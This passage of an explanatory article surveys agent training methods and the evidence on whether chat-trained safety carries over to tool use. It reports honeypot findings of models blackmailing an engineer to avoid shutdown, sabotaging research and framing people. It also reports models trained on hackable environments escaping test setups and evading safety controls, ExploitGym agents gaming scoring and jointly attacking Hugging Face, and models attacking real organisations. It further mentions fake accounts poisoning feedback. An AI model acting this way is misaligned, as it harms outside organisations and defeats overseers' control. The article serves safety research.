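Ordinary reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but reduced the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. Chen and colleagues call this "exploration collapse", because the model settles on a narrow set of strategies. Learning to predict before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. In Sokoban, though, most of the improvement in single attempts came from the coordinates, while in FrozenLake most of it came from prediction.

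The method depends on accurate information about the environment. When the model trained on its own descriptions and predictions instead of the true states, its Sokoban score fell to 39.2%, below the 52.7% it reached with no prediction training. A game can supply its true state, but a commercial service usually returns only the response to the agent's call. Chen and colleagues report results from single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

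The "new environments" in the title are new to the language model, but the agent then trains in them. After training on Sokoban, the agent solved 15.9% of FrozenLake games, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model. Prediction helped the agent learn an unfamiliar environment, but what it learned about one game didn't help with another. A developer could use the method to prepare an agent for a known tool, but not for one that a customer attaches after release.

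### Trying a tool before relying on it

An agent can learn about such a tool during the task if it has learned to test tools first. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trained agents to do this with a method called ToolMaster. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced rollouts in which it called the available tools with sample inputs to see how they behaved, then used what it learned to solve the task. The students imitated these rollouts, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct answer and the right format.

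ToolMaster's teacher had instructions to investigate, so its demonstrations show the student how to find missing information, unlike those of the expert who already knows which door is locked.

On a benchmark similar to the training tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 43.4% to 66.4%. When the demonstrations left out trials and corrections, it reached 61.5%, so including them accounts for about five points of the gain. On two benchmarks from outside the training data, the trained model's scores rose from 69% to 86% and from 16.7% to 37.4%. The stronger Qwen3-8B gained only 3 and 6.4 points. Gao and colleagues also found that the method helped more on questions that required tools unlike those in training, and reduced the agent's preference for familiar tools.

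A few trial calls reveal a tool's usual behaviour but often miss its rare failures. If a tool times out in 5% of calls, five trial calls have a 23% chance of producing a timeout. A tool may also work during the trial calls and reach its usage limit later.

Trials take time, and some do damage. An agent can safely test a calculator, but testing a tool that deletes records may delete one. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards or an isolated test environment. Their reward doesn't discourage harmful trials, because it depends only on the format and the final answer.

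### Training on real use

Developers can also collect rollouts from the released agent, train on them and release the improved version. This is the closest equivalent to DAgger for agents, because real users set the tasks and real tools provide the observations. When the developer collects the data, q, π and Env are the same as in deployment. The gap returns only as the model, the tools or the users change.

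*Agent-World* simulates this cycle with synthetic tasks. In each round, the agent attempts new tasks, another model diagnoses its failures, and the agent trains on harder tasks of the kinds it failed. After two rounds, the 14-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 29.5% to 38.1% on database tasks and from 52.4% to 55.8% on a broader tool-use benchmark. The comparison doesn't include an agent that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself rather than the diagnosis. The cycle also doesn't include the real tools an agent would use in deployment.

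Real use would supply the missing observations at the rate they occur. In the timeout example, 10,000 deployment rollouts would contain about 25,000 timeouts, compared with 500 in training. But a message that appears once in a million calls would have only a 39% chance of appearing in those rollouts. Developers would need either very many users or a simulator that can repeat the message once someone has seen it.

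DAgger also requires an expert to say what the agent should have done, which users seldom do. They may accept an edit, undo it or give up, and the developer has to turn this behaviour into a reward. If an agent adds up only half of a sales table and the user accepts the total without noticing, the agent gets rewarded for a mistake. NVIDIA advises developers to compare a reward function with their own judgement on 50 to 100 outputs before training. To do this with real users, developers would have to read the users' work and know what they wanted.

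Standard GRPO is also difficult to use because it compares several rollouts of the same task, and an agent can't send eight versions of an email to find out which works best. The developer could copy the user's files and tools and let the agent repeat the task there, but the copy might differ from the original. On-policy distillation needs only one rollout, but the teacher must know how to respond to the unfamiliar tool.

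Privacy limits which rollouts a developer can use. An agent's history may contain a company's source code, customer records or passwords, which the model could memorize during training. Removing them protects users but may remove the details that explain why an action failed. If companies with unusual internal systems are the least willing to share their data, the training tasks will underrepresent the environments where the agent most needs practice.

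Mistakes are also more harmful in deployment, because a failed rollout can lose someone's data, whereas in a simulator it only wastes computation. Developers can restrict learning to tasks with reversible actions, such as suggesting an edit for approval, but the agent then learns little about irreversible actions, where recovery is hardest.

Anyone who can influence the feedback can influence the model. Suppose honest users of one rarely used tool supply 0.5% of all ratings, and a group of fake accounts supplies another 1%, all about the same tool. The fake accounts then provide two thirds of that tool's ratings but are hard to notice among all ratings. A website or tool provider could similarly return text that leads the agent to behave in ways users are likely to approve. Developers can limit how much any one source contributes and test each new version before release, but the tests have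 to include the tool under attack.

Continued training may also damage other skills. The results for Nemotron 3 Super suggest that training only on the latest failures would be risky. DAgger avoids this by keeping the data from all earlier rounds. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses another safeguard during distillation: for some prompts, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from the start of that stage, which discourages changes in behaviour on those tasks. The same method could protect an agent's skills during updates from real use, but a frozen copy preserves bad behaviour as well as good.

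## Does good behaviour learned in conversation carry over to acting with tools?

An agent has to keep within limits, for example by refusing to help with a crime or leaving other people's systems alone. Developers have taught much of this through RLHF on conversations. This trains the model on its own answers, so there is little policy-induced shift. But giving the same model tools changes its tasks, its observations and the form of its actions.

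A chat answer is only text, whereas an agent's action can combine text y with a tool call c. The reward in a conversation, r(x, y), doesn't depend on c. Suppose two models write the same refusal whenever someone asks them to delete a colleague's files, but one of them would also delete the files if it had a tool for doing so. Both earn the same reward in every conversation without tools, so more of these conversations can't distinguish them. Whether a model deletes the files when it has the tool therefore depends on how it generalises from its training.

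### The same requests with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to test whether five models' refusals in chat carried over to tool use. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls on up to 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. At that rate, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in chat would make unsafe tool calls on about 59% of all harmful requests.

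A model can also refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same response. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found such cases in all six models they tested, and 219 remained even with system prompts that stressed safety. Enforcing rules in software while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

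*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same contradiction in open-weight models, where 33.6% of harmful calls came with a genuine written refusal. A developer who graded only the text would count about a third of these harmful calls as safe. The other two thirds came with no such refusal, so the contradiction accounts for only part of the problem.

Models may make unsafe tool calls because whatever produces refusals in chat becomes weaker when they choose an action. In four of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, the internal signal associated with chat refusals was weaker at that point, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation. When restoring it did work, the model mostly dropped the call instead of making a safe one.

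Text-only training can still reduce harmful tool calls. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on written refusals, without any tool calls, and tested them on other kinds of harmful request. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the model made fewer harmful calls and kept the benign behaviour tested. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of benign calls fell to 80.7%, so it may have become less likely to use the tool for any request. Each result comes from a single training run.

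### Why Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional workplaces, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, other training had produced it, or safety training had failed to cover such situations.

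When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for teaching helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary conversation without tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on patterns from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

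To find better training data, they used "honeypots", simulated tasks that give an agent an opportunity to misbehave. The three honeypots involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. These are the average rates of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 after supervised fine-tuning on different data:

| Additional training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
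| Good conduct in similar honeypots | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice before a final rewrite | – | 19% |

The result in the second row is surprising because every training example showed an assistant turning down an opportunity very like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues describe these responses as on-policy, so neither the source of the text nor the choice of situation was obviously wrong. For the next row, they told the model to think carefully about matters such as honesty and established rules, then deleted that instruction before training on the model's responses. This resembles self-distillation, but the student learned from fixed text.

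They also tried selecting good responses with the preference model from RLHF, but this worked less well than using another language model. They suspect that the preference model was poor at evaluating conduct in these scenarios. If so, a developer who adds agent tasks to RLHF may also need to retrain the preference model.

The advice data provides the best evidence that values taught in conversation can carry over to agents. It contained only chats in which the assistant discussed what a user facing a dilemma should do, whereas the honeypots required the model to choose its own actions and use tools. The model trained on advice also did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour.

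If conversations alone can fix the problem, the lack of tools in the earlier data can't be all that was wrong with it. The content of the conversations clearly mattered. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step the rate was 19%, even though the data still consisted of advice in chats.

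In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Anthropic similarly reports that teaching models their specification, a document that describes how they should behave, improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

### Adding tools to safety training

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether more varied training environments help. They began with reinforcement learning on harmful requests and attempts to get around the model's safety training, most with little or no system prompt. They then added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to some of these tasks but kept the users' messages the same. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always talking to the model.

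Even so, the rate of misconduct in the honeypots fell faster. *Teaching Claude Why* calls this reduction substantial in its introduction, but in its results it describes a "small but significant" improvement in the speed of learning. The experiment changed the system prompts as well as the tools, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

Training on agent tasks that closely match a test can be too narrow to produce good behaviour elsewhere. After training on synthetic honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference. Since making progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic has found other concerning behaviour by simulating a wide range of deployments.

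The evidence against the second explanation, that other training produced the misconduct, is limited. Kutasov and colleagues cite an experiment in which the improvements from better data lasted through reinforcement learning and even the baseline model's behaviour improved. But that experiment used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show what happens when a model trains on coding or hacking tasks whose rewards sometimes favour misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such rewards.

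### When agent tasks reward cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Anthropic reviewed its training environments and found problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration in more than 10% of them. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic then deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 environments it knew to be vulnerable.

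In simulations, this model was more willing than Anthropic's production models to escape its test environment, attack infrastructure and get around safety controls. Yet it could appear largely normal on broad safety evaluations. The experiment supports the idea that rewards in some tasks can lead to misconduct in others, and that general tests can miss this misconduct. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where faulty environments make up a much smaller share of the data.

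OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes related behaviour in ordinary training runs. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to read the original and copied it, and the reward reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, agents also probed systems outside their task more and more often, particularly when the expected tools were missing or broken.

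These agents learned from their own rollouts, as proponents of on-policy training recommend. Sampling from the agents let them discover shortcuts that no demonstration would have contained, and the checks then rewarded those shortcuts.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit specified weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the agents found a way to communicate and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

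Researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents still tried to get credit for their tasks. Most of those that joined the attack during its busiest hour were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, and many also looked for solutions.

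The agents don't appear to have mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR found agents that explicitly recognised they were exceeding their instructions, and none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents did observe some limits. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. Yet both were on a board whose members were already using a system they had broken into. A few agents considered alerting a person, but METR found none that tried. This suggests that the agents could recognise misconduct without reliably refraining from it, much as models in the refusal tests wrote that they would not help and then made the tool call.

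METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and some of its searches covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The lack of an example therefore doesn't prove that no agent believed the attack was allowed.

### Anthropic's models on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

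At first, the models did treat real systems as part of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to evidence against this:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must belong to the exercise. It continued the attack in all four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a harmful software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.
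- An internal research model concluded late in its run that the target was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as evidence that someone had staged the environment. The date was correct but looked false, perhaps because most of the model's training text was older, which makes this an example of environment shift. Practice in simulations might also teach a model to assume that realistic targets are fake, though Anthropic did not test this.

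Anthropic cautions that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The newest model's better conduct could be due to improved training or to clearer evidence that its target was real.

### Training, containment or instructions?

Weak containment explains how the agents reached real organisations, but not why they continued after recognising that they shouldn't. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it had also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*).

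An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also makes it hard to blame everything on misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Instructions probably mattered too. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could search, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would likely have kept them off the internet. Unclear limits explain the attack on Hugging Face less convincingly, because the agents knew that ExploitGym required a particular method and discussed how to get around that rule.

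Still, the same weights can behave very differently when the prompt and the program around them change. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production setup could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Perhaps the agents behaved better because the setup resembled the conditions of their safety training. But the production prompt for Codex also encourages agents to stay within bounds, so they may have been following a clearer instruction. If participation in the Hugging Face attack had fallen by a factor of 100, about seven of the 700 agents would still have joined.

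The evidence for reward-seeking is the agents' stated reasons and the increase in similar behaviour during training. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the faulty tasks, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic did not present reward hacking as a confirmed cause of its own incidents.

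The role of unfamiliar situations is also unclear. OpenAI argues that the message board took the agents outside their usual training conditions, in which agents collaborate through an official tool. But it also found that agents had occasionally improvised similar channels during training, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. The board was therefore partly familiar to the research model.

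It is unclear from these reports whether the model never learned to apply its safety limits to tools, or whether later training on agent tasks weakened limits that once worked. Developers could find out by giving the same harmful requests, in chat and with tools, to versions of the model saved before and after the agent training. If the earlier version already behaved worse with tools than in chat, the safety training had failed to cover tool use. The agent training would be the more likely cause if the gap appeared only in the later version.

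Developers are acting on both possibilities. OpenAI plans to add examples of safe agent behaviour earlier in training, to use reward models for alignment in more of its reinforcement learning, and to train agents to handle unverified messages from other agents. Anthropic is repairing or removing environments that reward misconduct and expanding its alignment training. Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment of the incidents that it still struggles to find the most concerning behaviour before release.
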